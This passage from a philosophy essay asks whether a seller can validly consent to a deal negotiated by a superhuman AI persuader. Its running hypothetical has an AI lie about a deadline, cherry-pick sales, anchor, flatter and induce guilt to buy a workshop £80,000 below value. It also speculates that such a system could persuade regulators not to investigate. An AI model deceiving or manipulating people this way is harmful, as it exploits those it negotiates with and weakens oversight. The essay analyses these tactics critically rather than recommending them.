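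The concession matters for a superhuman persuader, because the owner lacks most of the protection Hayek had in mind. She listens only to the AI for a whole afternoon, with no rival bidder to contradict it, and the only other sellers she hears about are three that it picked. Advertising may also be a misleading guide to how much one persuader can do. In the 1980s The New York Review of Books reported that few people still credited advertising with creating demand for whole kinds of goods, but that almost all experts thought it could shift people between brands. A bargain is closer to a choice of brand, because the owner already wants money and the AI only has to get her to accept this buyer at this price.

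A follower of Hayek could still say that the owner was free to end the conversation and call an estate agent, and that the best way to counter one persuader is to hear from several.

### Arrington's four tests

Arrington brought Hayek's argument into philosophy. He asked whether advertising violates people's autonomy, roughly their control over their own choices, and examined the question in four ways.

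Arrington first asked whether a desire produced by advertising is a person's own. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he held that a desire is her own if she wants to have it. A kleptomaniac who seeks treatment, for example, disowns her desire to steal. Arrington disowned a desire for A-1 Steak Sauce that he blamed on a repetitive commercial. But he accepted most of the desires that advertising gave him. His evidence was that he often bought the same products again without regret.

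Arrington next considered whether the desire is rational. Shoppers never know every fact about a product, so he required only that they know the facts relevant to what they already want. If a shopper wants to feel well dressed, a shirt's popularity is relevant.

His test of free choice was whether a person could have responded to a good reason against buying. By this test, a man who buys a sports car knowing that it will leave his family short of food is acting under compulsion. Most buyers of the car could have responded to such a reason, so they choose freely.

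The last test concerned control. On Arrington's definition, to control someone you must intend her to do a certain thing, your intention must bring it about, and you must intend to ensure that every necessary condition for it is met. A brainwasher does all of this, while a teacher only offers something that students may take up if they are interested. Arrington thought advertisers were like teachers, because they rely on desires that people already have. For example, an advertisement for hair dye has no effect on a man who is content to look old.

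Roger Crisp disputed all four answers in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, an exchange Aylsworth sets out in *Autonomy and Manipulation*. Crisp pointed out that most people want not to be manipulated without their knowledge, so a secretly planted desire conflicts with at least one of their other desires. They also can't weigh a motive they don't know they have. He challenged the definition of control by imagining an evil genius who makes you dance a jig by working on a desire you already had. You would be under his control even though he had not supplied every condition for the dance.

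The evil genius is a convincing counterexample, but Crisp's appeal to the desire not to be manipulated is less convincing, because people sometimes welcome manipulation. Aylsworth describes a smoker who asks a hypnotist to make her quit and does not mind how he does it. Aylsworth concludes that the test is whether a person would, on reflection, accept how her desire came about. He expects most advertising would fail this test, since few consumers think someone else's profit is a good reason to manipulate them.

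Arrington's defence is harder to apply to the workshop than to steak sauce. His evidence that people accept their desires is that they go back for more, but the owner can sell her building only once. He also relies on the market to correct misleading advertisements, because disappointed customers stop buying. That pressure is weak when the customer wouldn't have come back anyway. He mentions the economist Philip Nelson's argument that heavy advertising is a sign of quality, since it wouldn't pay to spend much on a bad product. But an AI can produce forty claims about the property market for almost nothing, so the owner can learn very little from their number.

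Like Hayek, Arrington conceded that the power of a persuasive technique can matter. He wrote that if an advertiser found a subliminal technique that drove everybody to buy Lear jets and starve, we could properly censure it for infringing our autonomy. His defence therefore depends on advertising being fairly weak.

### Buss and Cohen on whether manipulation is so bad

The philosopher Sarah Buss makes an argument that does not depend on persuaders being weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2005 that manipulation leaves the target's autonomy intact, because it does not take away the target's choice and usually presupposes that the target will choose. She also argued that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship, which may be impossible without managing the other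 person's feelings to some degree.

Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, reject the first step. They take Buss to hold that a person acts autonomously if she makes the choice she sees as justified in the circumstances. If scientists put your brain in a vat and fed you the experience of choosing pancakes each morning, you would see the choice as justified, but there would be no pancakes and you would have no mouth. Martin and Strudler deny that this choice would be autonomous, and infer that factual error can reduce autonomy.

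They allow two exceptions. Suppose Columbus sailed west to reach India, knowing he might be wrong. His decision was still his own, because it was a reasonable gamble. It would also have been his own if he had ignored the evidence and trusted an astrologer, because the error would have been his fault.

A defender of the permissive view can use these exceptions. The owner knew that the AI worked for the buyer. If she relied on its account of the market without checking, the defender could say that she gambled or was careless, and that either way the decision was hers. How fair this is depends on how easily she could have avoided the error. Martin and Strudler also mention false beliefs tailored to a person's weaknesses, and it seems harsh to blame her for missing an error that the AI designed so that she would miss it.

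Buss applies her first step to deception as well as manipulation, since a person who believes a lie still makes choices. If that is enough for valid consent, then consent obtained with the false deadline is valid too. The permissive view, which condemns lies but excuses manipulation, therefore needs some other reason to treat lies differently.

Martin and Strudler suggest that when we take someone's word for something, we give him control over that part of our decision, and if he deceives us he betrays the trust that gave him this control. A guilt trip doesn't need trust to work. This might justify treating the deadline differently from the guilt trip, but it also makes the list of cheap sales look worse, because the list relies on her trust.

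The second step of Buss's argument does not help the buyer much, because someone may well want to be courted, but few sellers want a stranger to talk them out of £80,000. According to the encyclopedia, one can also grant Buss's examples and deny that manipulation is wrongful where an autonomous person would accept it. A trader might accept haggling in general, including bluffs, because she expects to gain from it about as often as she loses, but she would not have that reason to accept it from an opponent she never beats.

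Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further than Buss. He denies that manipulation is even wrong other things being equal, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also denies that it is inherently bad, calling it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or make matters worse. In his 2025 book, quoted in the encyclopedia, he writes that it is "not even typically bad". An example is calming a nervous guest by non-rational means so that conversation can start.

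This conclusion depends largely on Cohen's broad use of "manipulation", a word that usually implies criticism. Even if we accept his neutral sense, we still have to explain what is wrong with the bad cases, and calming a guest is a poor model for them. Some of what happens in a negotiation fits his account. If the AI's compliments had only kept the owner from taking offence at £240,000 and walking out, they might have helped both sides reach a deal they wanted. But the same compliments can also affect how the two sides divide the gains, and the owner loses the full amount of any reduction in the price.

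### Bluffing as a game

Business ethicists have their own version of the permissive view. In 1968 Albert Carr argued that business is a game with its own ethics. He compared it with poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing a friend out of a good hand (reproduced in Lee, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). His examples of bluffing, which Vested Way quotes, include "conscious misstatements" as well as silence and tactful exaggeration.

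The comparison with poker suggests an argument from consent. Everyone at a poker table knows that the others may bluff, and agrees to this by sitting down to play. If negotiators likewise agree to the rules of negotiation, and those rules allow bluffing, nobody who loses to a bluff has grounds to complain.

Carr's argument defends more than the permissive view needs. His rules seem loose enough to allow the false deadline, and anyone who thinks lies invalidate consent has to reject that part of them. The argument also assumes that people know they are playing. A professional property dealer knows this, but a woman who had no plans to sell when the call came may have learned the rules only from the conversation itself.

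Alan Strudler, Martin's co-author, defends a much narrower licence to deceive. In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* (2023), he considers only deception about reservation prices, as when a buyer who would pay £450,000 says he can't go above £400,000. Strudler thinks that consent does not justify even this, and appeals instead to assumption of risk. A spectator at a baseball game doesn't give the batter permission to hit her, but she knows that balls fly into the crowd and takes the risk. In the same way, a negotiator who knows that people misstate their limits takes the risk that her opponent will. Strudler adds the condition that she must assume this risk in a suitably fair context.

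Dees and Cramton are less comfortable with bluffing. In *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* (1991), they argue that moral obligations rest on trust that others will follow the same rules, and weaken where that trust has no basis. This gives a negotiator some excuse for hiding his limit from someone who is probably hiding hers. But in *Deception and Mutual Trust*, a reply to Strudler, they insist that deception in negotiation is still regrettable, and refuse to call it benign.

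These defences are most plausible when the two sides are roughly equal, and much less plausible when only one side can play well. Carr's holds up best, because the rules of poker require players to know the game, not to be equally good at it, so a novice who loses to a champion has still lost fairly. Human negotiators are unequal too, and a couple who buy a car from an experienced dealer can't usually get out of the contract because he was more experienced.

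Dees and Cramton's excuse works less well for the AI, because it is a kind of self-defence. The owner might reasonably bluff to protect herself from the AI. But her bluffs pose little risk to an AI that can infer her limit from her hesitations, so it can't excuse its conduct as protecting the buyer from them.

Strudler's defence depends on whether the context is fair. If a context is fair whenever both sides know the rules and can walk away, the owner accepted the same risk as anyone else. If fairness also requires that each side have some chance of holding its own, she did not, and the defence fails whenever the persuader is superhuman. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan gives some support to the more demanding reading. She thinks manipulation is wrong because it sets up unfair terms of social exchange, which can be done without threats or lies.

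The drawbacks of the more demanding reading are that it protects the owner by treating her as unable to look after herself and that it would be hard to confine to AI. But the example of the baseball spectator also suggests a limit to the lenient reading. The spectator can accept the risk of a stray ball because she has some idea how often one comes her way. Someone who has only ever haggled with people may badly underestimate the risk of haggling with a superhuman persuader.

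### How hard people are to fool

The concessions that Hayek and Arrington made would matter less if people were good at resisting persuasion. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that they are. He reasons that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have stopped listening, so people must have ways to filter what they hear, which he calls "open vigilance". People compare a claim with what they already believe, assess the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has reason to mislead them. Mercier thinks that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and that people reject good information more often than they accept bad information.

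Evidence about advertising gives him some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence in 1997 and concluded that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power over consumers. Aylsworth notes that nobody has replicated the famous cinema experiment on subliminal advertising, and that the man behind it was accused of faking his data.

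If Mercier is right, the owner was not helpless, because she knew whose side the AI was on and that should have put her on guard. But most of this evidence concerns one message sent to many people, who can ignore it, whereas the AI talks to one person and answers her doubts. Aylsworth says the techniques that worried Arrington and Crisp already seem mild compared with advertising that uses people's emails, browsing and location.

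Vigilance might also work in the AI's favour. A careful listener trusts a speaker who turns out to be right, and the owner has checked the roof. Mercier's argument gives us reason to doubt that anyone has a simple trick for controlling people, but a persuader could still earn their trust by meeting the standards they use to judge a speaker. Experiments on AI persuasion are a better guide to how often that happens than advertising's record.

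### The verdict on the workshop

On the permissive view, the owner's only serious complaint is the false deadline, which invalidates her consent if she would otherwise have refused £380,000.

The other five moves do not invalidate the sale. The roof was a good reason for the owner to lower her price. She could refuse the opening bid, and she was free to ask the AI to slow down when it made forty claims in ten minutes. She was also entitled to give way to flattery or to sympathy for the buyer's family. The three cheap sales are the least certain case, because describing them as typical of the area would have been deceptive. If the AI merely mentioned them, the owner could have looked for others, and a buyer's negotiator has no general duty to make the seller's case for her.

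So if the deadline made no difference, she is bound, and the £80,000 that the roof does not account for is what she lost by bargaining badly. The rule would also do little to restrain a superhuman persuader, because an AI that could get the workshop for £380,000 with the other five moves would lose nothing by leaving out the lie.

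## The view that competitive markets reward the exploitation of human weaknesses

Defenders of the permissive view, including Hayek, rely partly on competition to protect people from persuaders. Some economists and legal scholars think competition also pushes firms to exploit their customers' weaknesses. A firm that doesn't may lose business to one that does, however decent the people who run either firm. If so, firms will adopt superhuman persuaders to avoid losing business to competitors that use them.

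### Market manipulation

In the 1990s, American legal scholars began using psychologists' findings about cognitive bias to correct the economic analysis of law. Hanson and Kysar (1999), in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, thought that their colleagues had not taken these findings far enough. Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for instance, had noted that people judge a product's risks differently depending on how a warning presents them, and advised regulators to require vivid warnings that describe consequences as losses. This advice treats the bias as fixed and something a regulator can allow for. But a manufacturer gains if people think its product is safer than it is, and it can use the same research to influence them through advertising, promotion and pricing, despite the warning on the label.

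Hanson and Kysar concluded that the strength of a bias depends partly on what other people in the market stand to gain from it. Scholars were then arguing over whether consumers overestimate or underestimate the dangers of products. Hanson and Kysar thought this mattered less than it seemed, because manufacturers would push consumers' estimates of the danger down either way.

They called this "market manipulation", and defined manipulation as using cognitive biases to influence what people perceive and therefore what they do. This definition is simpler than most of the philosophers', and it covers the £240,000 bid for the workshop if the bid works by anchoring. It also requires no particular intention. Hanson and Kysar thought that manufacturers would exploit biases "whether consciously or not". In a companion article, they gathered evidence from supermarkets, petrol stations and, above all,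 the cigarette industry.

### Phishing for phools

The Nobel-winning economists Akerlof and Shiller extended the idea to the whole economy in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They use "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests but not their own. A "phool" is anyone who falls for it.

Akerlof and Shiller distinguish two kinds of phool. Psychological phools go wrong because their emotions overrule their common sense or a cognitive bias makes them misread the situation. Mollie, a Las Vegas hotel worker addicted to slot machines, knows that she will lose and plays until her money is gone. Information phools reason well enough, but from information designed to mislead them. Shareholders of Enron, an American energy company, for example, saw large profits because the company booked the returns it expected from an investment as soon as it made it.

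More information would have helped Enron's shareholders, but it would do little for Mollie. The AI that bought the workshop treated the owner as both kinds of phool. It misled her with the selected sales and the false deadline, but its appeal to guilt about the buyer's family would have worked even if she had known everything about the market.

Akerlof and Shiller start from psychological evidence that people often make decisions against their own interests, in ways that others can predict. They add the economists' idea of equilibrium, which they explain with supermarket queues. The queues are usually about the same length because each new customer joins the shortest one. Investors likewise look for the best opportunity, so unusually large profits attract newcomers and soon disappear. Exploiting a weakness is one way to make an unusual profit, so sooner or later somebody will exploit any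 weakness that is profitable to exploit. Akerlof and Shiller call the result a phishing equilibrium.

Akerlof told the IMF that the book grew out of conversations some 25 years earlier with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman had described psychology as the study of humans as machines prone to error, and said the basic idea of economics was that someone always takes an unclaimed profit. The book roughly combines these two ideas.

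The argument doesn't require anyone to be wicked. "The problem is not that there are a lot of evil people," Akerlof and Shiller write in their preface, which Evonomics reproduces. A manager who refuses to take advantage of customers earns less than her competitors and may lose her job to someone with fewer scruples. Akerlof and Shiller accept that social norms hold back some phishing, but they think even firms run by people of integrity usually have to join in to survive.

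One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells 880-calorie cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping centres, where hurried people will smell them. Its founders chose the sites carefully, but if they had not started the chain, someone else would have opened something similar.

Gyms are a better-documented example. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier collected data on more than 7,500 gym members in and around Boston. New members overestimated how often they would go. Most of those without a subsidy chose a monthly contract that renewed automatically, and 80 per cent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. They lost an average of $600 a year out of the $1,400 they spent. All 83 clubs that offered such contracts let members cancel in person, but only 7 per cent let them cancel by phone. Fifty-four accepted a letter, and 25 of those required it to be notarised.

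Akerlof and Shiller describe people as having two sets of tastes. One is for what would really be good for them, and the other determines what they actually choose, as if a monkey on the shoulder were making the decisions. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a point where nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Akerlof and Shiller do not dispute the proof, but they say the market achieves this according to the monkeys' tastes.

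They also blame phishing for the 2008 financial crisis. Akerlof told the IMF that banks issuing securities had once wanted accurate credit ratings and would not leave an agency over a low one. When banking became more competitive, agencies that gave low ratings lost business, so the agencies overrated mortgage securities while the public still trusted their ratings. The economist Arnold Kling replies in an Econlib review that many banks kept the securities they had created, which suggests that they had fooled themselves. If Kling is right, the crisis is a poor example of deception, though competition could still have rewarded optimists who believed what they were selling.

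Tabarrok, reviewing the book in 2015, found that earlier works of behavioural economics had already covered most of it. This seems fair about the examples but less so about the claim that competition makes exploitation routine, though that claim needs a better defence than Akerlof and Shiller give it. The magazine Prospect complained that they did not explore whether firms could succeed by behaving better. If a gym cheats its members, for example, a rival could tell them so and offer an honest contract. In 2006, two other economists worked out the conditions under which this strategy would fail.

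### Why an honest rival may not help

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson study products with a visible price and a hidden extra one, such as printers. Over a printer's life, the ink can cost ten times as much as the printer, yet in one survey only 3 per cent of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. In a British survey, half of the respondents knew nothing about what their own bank charged for common services.

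If all customers were rational, firms would gain nothing by hiding a price. Customers would assume that a hidden price was high, so any firm with a better price would publish it, and the others would have to do the same. Gabaix and Laibson therefore assume that some customers do not think about add-ons at all unless somebody draws their attention to them.

Their example is a hotel. Suppose a room costs £100 to provide. Extras such as parking and phone calls cost the hotel nothing, and it can charge up to £60 for them. A guest who thinks ahead can avoid buying them, for instance by arranging a taxi, but she would pay £20 to be spared the trouble. Half of the guests are wary and plan ahead in this way. The other half are unwary, so they overlook the extras when they book and end up paying for them.

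Hotels compete on the advertised price of a room. Suppose a room costs £100 to provide, and the unwary half of guests pay £60 each for extras. A hotel that charged £100 for the room would make an average profit of £30 per guest from the extras. Rivals undercut one another until that profit is gone, which happens at a room price of £70. In general, the room price equals the cost of the room minus the share of unwary guests times the price of the extras, which here is 100 − ½ × 60 = 70.

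| | Hotel with hidden extras | Honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | £70 | £100 |
| Total cost to an unwary guest | £130 | £100 |
| Total cost to a wary guest, including her trouble | £90 | £100 |

Suppose a hotel now tries to win customers by being honest. It charges £100 with everything included and advertises that its rivals' extras are a trap. An unwary guest who misses the warning sees only that £100 is more than £70. A guest who understands the warning becomes wary, and her best option is to book a rival's £70 room and avoid the extras. The honest hotel would have to charge less than £90 to attract her, and at that price it would lose money on every room. Its campaign therefore saves her £40 without benefiting the hotel.

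Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Teaching customers to avoid a mistake makes them less profitable to every firm, including the one that taught them, so no firm has a reason to do it even if advertising is free. Competition forces the hotels to use everything they take from unwary guests to subsidise wary ones, so the hotels make no excess profit. The wary guests get a £100 room for £70 and don't want the system to end.

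The arrangement also wastes effort. An average pair of guests spends £220 in money and effort on two rooms that cost £200 to provide. The £20 difference is the value of the wary guest's effort to avoid extras that cost nothing to supply.

The result holds only if enough guests are unwary. A hotel can charge £60 for extras and sell them only to the unwary, or charge £20 and sell them to everyone. With these numbers, the high price brings in more if over a third of guests are unwary (20 ÷ 60). Below a third, there is an equilibrium in which hotels advertise a £20 charge for extras, the room costs £80, and everyone pays £100. Educating guests can therefore work, but it has to reach many of them, and until it does, it raises what the remaining unwary guests pay. If the unwary share fell from 50 to 40 per cent, the room price would rise to £76, and those still unwary would pay £136.

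Customers also learn from experience. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer of these bank fees the longer they have had an account. They expect any one trick to fade as customers learn about it, but new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new tricks.

### From general weaknesses to particular people

In these accounts, firms exploit weaknesses that many people share. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, argued that technology was making it possible to exploit the weaknesses of individuals as well. A price of $9.99 works on shoppers in general because they see it as closer to $9 than to $10. A company that records what each customer does can look for one person's weaknesses and reach her whenever it likes.

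Calo's examples included a marketing study that purported to show that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products in such "prime vulnerability moments". He also imagined a man who is trying not to snack and gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when he is least likely to resist. Calo thought firms would be able to trigger weaknesses as well as find them. He called market manipulation "nudging for profit". A nudge is a small change in how choices are presented that steers people while leaving them free to refuse.

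Calo argues that the combination of detailed records, an interface designed by the seller, and constant access to the customer is new, even if shops have always put sweets by the till. His proposed remedies aim to change firms' incentives. For example, he would make firms offer a paid version of their services with more privacy, so that firms depended less on using customers' data against them.

The queue argument implies only that someone will eventually find a profitable weakness, which can take people years. A superhuman persuader that negotiates with thousands of people a day could find one faster by trying a new approach in each conversation and keeping the ones that work. It could also find a weakness that only one person has, which no human firm would think worth researching.

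The AI might not even have to find a weakness, since it could create one. Kling quotes Akerlof and Shiller's remark that markets will exploit a weakness that can be "profitably generated and primed". The workshop owner did not feel guilty about the buyer's family until the AI mentioned them. In the hotel example, a wary guest costs the hotel £30 and an unwary one earns it £30, so the hotel would gain £60 by talking a wary guest into forgetting about the extras. It would lose the same amount by teaching an unwary guest to avoid them.

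Reading people individually also changes the model, because Gabaix and Laibson assume that hotels can't turn wary guests away without losing the unwary ones too. They don't work out what happens if one hotel can, but their assumptions suggest an answer. Suppose one hotel has an AI that can tell from a short chat which guests are unwary. It offers them a room for £69, refuses everyone else, and makes £29 on each booking. Its rivals are left with the wary guests, who lose their discount because the rivals now have to charge £100 in total, say £80 for the room and £20 for the extras. The first hotel can then raise its room price to £79, and any guest who still overlooks the extras pays £139 in total.

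If every hotel had an equally good AI, though, hotels would compete for the unwary guests until a room cost £40, and those guests would pay £100 including £60 of extras. In this model, skill at exploiting people does most harm when only some firms have it. But competition limits the harm only if guests keep comparing advertised prices. An AI that talks to each guest in private and quotes each a different price may be able to prevent this.

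### The workshop in a competitive market

A hotel guest who learns about the extras already has a £90 bargain that no honest hotel can match, but the workshop's owner has no such bargain. If a rival buyer showed her the two expensive sales that the AI had left out and offered £420,000, she and the rival would both gain. Rival buyers therefore have a reason to expose the AI's tricks, at least until their own bid looks attractive.

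This protects her only if a rival reaches her before she signs. The false deadline therefore matters more than it first seemed, because as well as hurrying her, it keeps her away from rivals who would profit by telling her the truth.

Competition among the buyers hurts the seller. A property firm that uses the AI gets a workshop for £380,000, while a firm that relies on honest arguments pays perhaps £460,000. The first firm can charge its tenants less. If the rental market is competitive, most of the £80,000 difference goes to the tenants through lower rents, the honest firm loses money, and the firm with the AI may be no richer than before. This can happen without anyone ordering the AI to manipulate people, because buyers choose whichever system gets the lowest prices and developers build the systems that buyers choose.

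### The critics

Kling objects that if markets really exploited every weakness, the sensible thing would be to avoid trading with anyone. In the 1990s, most people with an email account received advertisements for penis enlargement. Presumably a few bought something, which kept the emails coming, but most did not. Kling thinks competition, cultural norms and regulation together ensure that the firms that survive are mostly decent. He adds that Akerlof and Shiller give no way of predicting which markets will be bad.

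They could reply that they too believe in norms and regulation, and that they disagree with people who expect competition alone to prevent exploitation. That reply would not give Kling the predictions he demanded, but Gabaix and Laibson offer some. Their model predicts hidden charges when many customers overlook them, those who notice can easily avoid them, and firms cannot turn those customers away. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wanted more work of this kind. The reviewer agreed that phishing happens because of the invisible hand, Adam Smith's image for the way self-interest serves the public, but found the idea vague and asked which biases were at work in each case.

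Others think buyers can look after themselves. The Claremont Review of Books cites comparison shopping and laws against fraud, and criticizes Akerlof and Shiller for never measuring how much misperception there is. A 2015 review for LSE argues that online ratings reduce the opportunities for phishing, since people can avoid a dirty, overpriced hotel that former guests have rated poorly.

Ratings work well for dirty hotels because guests can see the dirt. They work less well when a customer never finds out that she was manipulated. The owner might give the AI five stars because it praised her fairness and she enjoyed the conversation. Comparison shopping is more useful to her, but she has to think of doing it.

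Akerlof and Shiller criticise *Laidlaw v. Organ*, an 1817 United States Supreme Court case. Organ knew that a treaty had ended the war with Britain, which was likely to raise the price of tobacco, so he bought a large quantity from Laidlaw. When Laidlaw asked about the order, Organ avoided the question. The price soared, and the court sided with Organ. Akerlof and Shiller think that letting the buyer or seller beware gives people a licence to phish. The Cato Institute's reviewer replies that people who are responsible for their own negotiating become better at it, and asks why Laidlaw did not wait and find out why Organ wanted so much tobacco.

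It is reasonable to expect a tobacco merchant to improve, since he will make many more deals and faces opponents of roughly his own ability. It is less reasonable to expect this of the workshop owner, who has only one building to sell. Akerlof and Shiller think people are most likely to overpay when they make a rare and expensive purchase. The AI, however, could learn from every seller it talks to.

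Cato's reviewer also observes that swindles are older than markets, and that businesses can phish regulators as well as customers. Harry Markopolos, an independent investigator, spent years trying to convince American regulators that the financier Bernard Madoff was a fraud, but they failed to follow his analysis. Superhuman persuaders would strengthen this objection. A system that can persuade an owner to give up £80,000 might also persuade an official not to investigate, so regulation might not restrain it.

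### Knowing what people really want

Kling's main complaint is that Akerlof and Shiller have no objective way to tell satisfying a customer from manipulating her. He thinks they call Cinnabon's customers phools because they find eating cinnamon rolls reprehensible. Everyone knows the rolls are unhealthy, most people who smell one walk past, and a bakery has to put its shops somewhere. The Claremont reviewer also defends the gym contracts. With a monthly pass each extra visit is free, which probably gets people to exercise more.

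Akerlof and Shiller reply that many of the results are ones no one could possibly want, such as obesity, alcoholism or lying awake over unpaid bills. But a person can want every roll she eats without wanting the obesity, and someone who drinks wine knowing the risks may think the wine is worth them. A bad result also doesn't show that anybody manipulated the person who suffers it. According to the Cato review, Akerlof and Shiller estimate that salesmen get one car buyer in three to pay $2,000 more than the lowest price the dealer would have accepted. In Schelling's terms, the buyer and the dealer have only split the gains from a bargain, and the dealer may have got his share just by being stubborn.

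Better evidence comes from what people say and do when nobody is selling them anything. Mollie goes to Gamblers Anonymous, which is good reason to think she doesn't want to gamble as she does. The gym members wrongly predicted how often they would go. Some of them may have wanted the contract to push themselves to exercise, but that doesn't explain why a club would demand a notarised letter before letting them cancel. There is no comparable evidence about most people who buy a cinnamon roll, and Kling is probably right about them.

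The hotel example avoids the problem because it involves no dispute about tastes. The unwary guest gets the same room as the wary one but ends up £40 worse off. We can say she would rather have kept the money without knowing what is good for her.

Bargains over price are usually like this, and the owner's minimum of £500,000 is some evidence of what she wanted before the AI called. It isn't conclusive, because the roof and the buyer's family may have given her reasons to accept less. One could apply an endorsement test by asking whether she would still approve of the sale, and of how the AI brought it about, if she could judge it under better conditions. Asking whether she is happy with it now would not be enough, because an AI that can change what she will accept for her workshop can probably also leave her pleased with the price, and the AI's owner has a commercial reason to make sure that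 it does.

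## The view that no one can freely consent to a superhuman persuader

On the strictest view, the workshop owner can never freely consent to a deal with an AI that can change what she will accept and also leave her pleased with the result. The view applies even if the AI tells no lies, makes no threats and pays a good price. Three arguments could support it. One concerns control, and the other two adapt philosophers' ideas about political freedom and free will.

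### The argument from control

1. A superhuman persuader can reliably get a yes or a no from the target, whichever it wants.
2. If one party can do this, the target's answer expresses that party's will and not her own.
3. An answer that does not express the target's own will is not valid consent.
4. So no one can validly consent to a superhuman persuader.

Suppose we could predict the owner's answer just from what the buyer wanted, and knowing her finances or plans would not improve the prediction. It would then be hard to see what we could learn about her from her signature.

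People can be predictable without being under anyone's control. Suppose a teacher shows each new class Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number. Every pupil can follow every step, and every year the whole class is convinced. The pupils have not simply adopted the teacher's will, because he could not have convinced them that there *is* a largest prime. They would have found the mistake. If they believed whatever he wrote on the board, they would seem to be under his control, even if he only ever wrote true things. A persuader therefore seems to threaten the target's independence by being able to convince them of either side of a question, rather than just by being reliably convincing.

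A superhuman persuader might lack that power. It could outperform every human persuader because it explained true things extraordinarily well, yet fail whenever it argued for something false. This may be optimistic. Robin McKenna points out in *Sophistry on Steroids?* that language models will argue for almost any position, within limits set in training, and compares them to the sophists of ancient Greece, whom he calls arguers for hire. Arguing for a position is easier than persuading people of it, but McKenna also thinks that most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides. The value of a workshop is surely such a question. A skilful enough AI might talk the owner down to £380,000 or up to £600,000, depending on who had hired it.

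The second premise also has a problem, because the AI might have this power and not use it. Suppose it sends the owner a single line offering £600,000, and she accepts because that is £100,000 more than her minimum. In a similar case described by Harry Frankfurt in 1969, a neuroscientist secretly monitors a man's brain, ready to make him choose a certain way if he is not going to do so himself. The man makes that choice unaided. Many philosophers think he is responsible for it, and Turyn (2026) notes in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* that the would-be intervener plays no causal role in what he does. The owner's acceptance seems to be her own for the same reason.

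A more plausible premise would be that the owner's yes is not her own if the means the persuader actually used would have produced a no just as easily. The AI could not have used the leaking roof to convince her that the building was worth more. But three expensive sales would have raised her hopes as much as three cheap ones lowered them, and a high opening bid would have raised her estimate. Guilt could have stopped her selling if the AI had talked about her tenants instead of the buyer's family. The revised premise explains fairly well what is wrong with using the sales, the opening bid and guilt in this way, but it counts only against particular methods, so it does not rule out every agreement with the system.

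### The argument from domination

1. A person is unfree in a choice if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with it, even if they never use that power.
2. A superhuman persuader has such power over the target's choice.
3. Valid consent requires a free choice.
4. So no one can validly consent to a superhuman persuader.

This argument would cover even the one-line offer of £600,000. Its first premise comes from republicanism, a tradition in political thought unrelated to the American party. Philip Pettit is its best-known living defender. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had compared a free choice to a row of open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could close them. He calls it domination when a person can do as he likes only because someone else lets him, as with a slave who has a kind master.

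In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies the idea to superintelligent AI. He argues that even if such a system always treated people well, they would be like the pets of a kind owner. He follows Pettit in holding that power is compatible with freedom only if the people it affects can contest it. Rulers must justify themselves to citizens, who can stop them if the justification fails to convince. That safeguard looks weak against a superhuman persuader, which could probably convince the citizens. Sparrow concludes that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

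His argument assumes a machine that could do almost anything to us, but an AI negotiating for a workshop can only talk. Whether skill at talking gives it the relevant kind of power depends on what counts as interference. For Pettit, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misrepresenting it through deception or manipulation. An offer that the target can reject doesn't interfere, because she keeps the options she already had. Giving her a true and relevant reason doesn't seem to interfere either. So a persuader has the power to dominate if it can deceive or manipulate people with impunity, but not merely because it argues superbly. A system that resembled the mathematics teacher would argue superbly without having that power, but a typical superhuman persuader would presumably have it.

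A human con artist has a weaker version of the same power over anyone who listens. Pettit can accept this, because he thinks domination comes in degrees and depends partly on how easily and safely one party could interfere with the other. He also distinguishes a mugger's momentary advantage from one that rests on a lasting inequality. The advantage of a persuader that talks to thousands of sellers and outmatches all of them looks more like the second kind. But Pettit does not require people to have equal influence. They pass his "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without unequal power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The owner could do this more easily if she were able to hang up and call an estate agent than if the AI controlled her only chance of a sale.

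The third premise is the hardest to accept. One of Pettit's modern examples of domination is an employer who can legally fire a worker at will. Suppose the worker buys the employer's old car at a fair price, and the employer never hints that her job depends on it. The employer could have penalised her for refusing, so she was not fully free in Pettit's sense, yet the sale seems valid. Domination is a good reason to object to the employer's power and to limit it, but it does not invalidate every agreement between them. Effective limits on a superhuman persuader's power would also end the domination, so the argument does not show that valid consent to such a persuader is impossible.

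### Plum and Sally

The third argument comes from a debate about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one possible future. Compatibilists think people could be morally responsible for their actions even if determinism were true. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues against them with four cases, described in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025). In each, Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons. He wants to make that decision, and he can understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them.

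1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. They do not intervene again.
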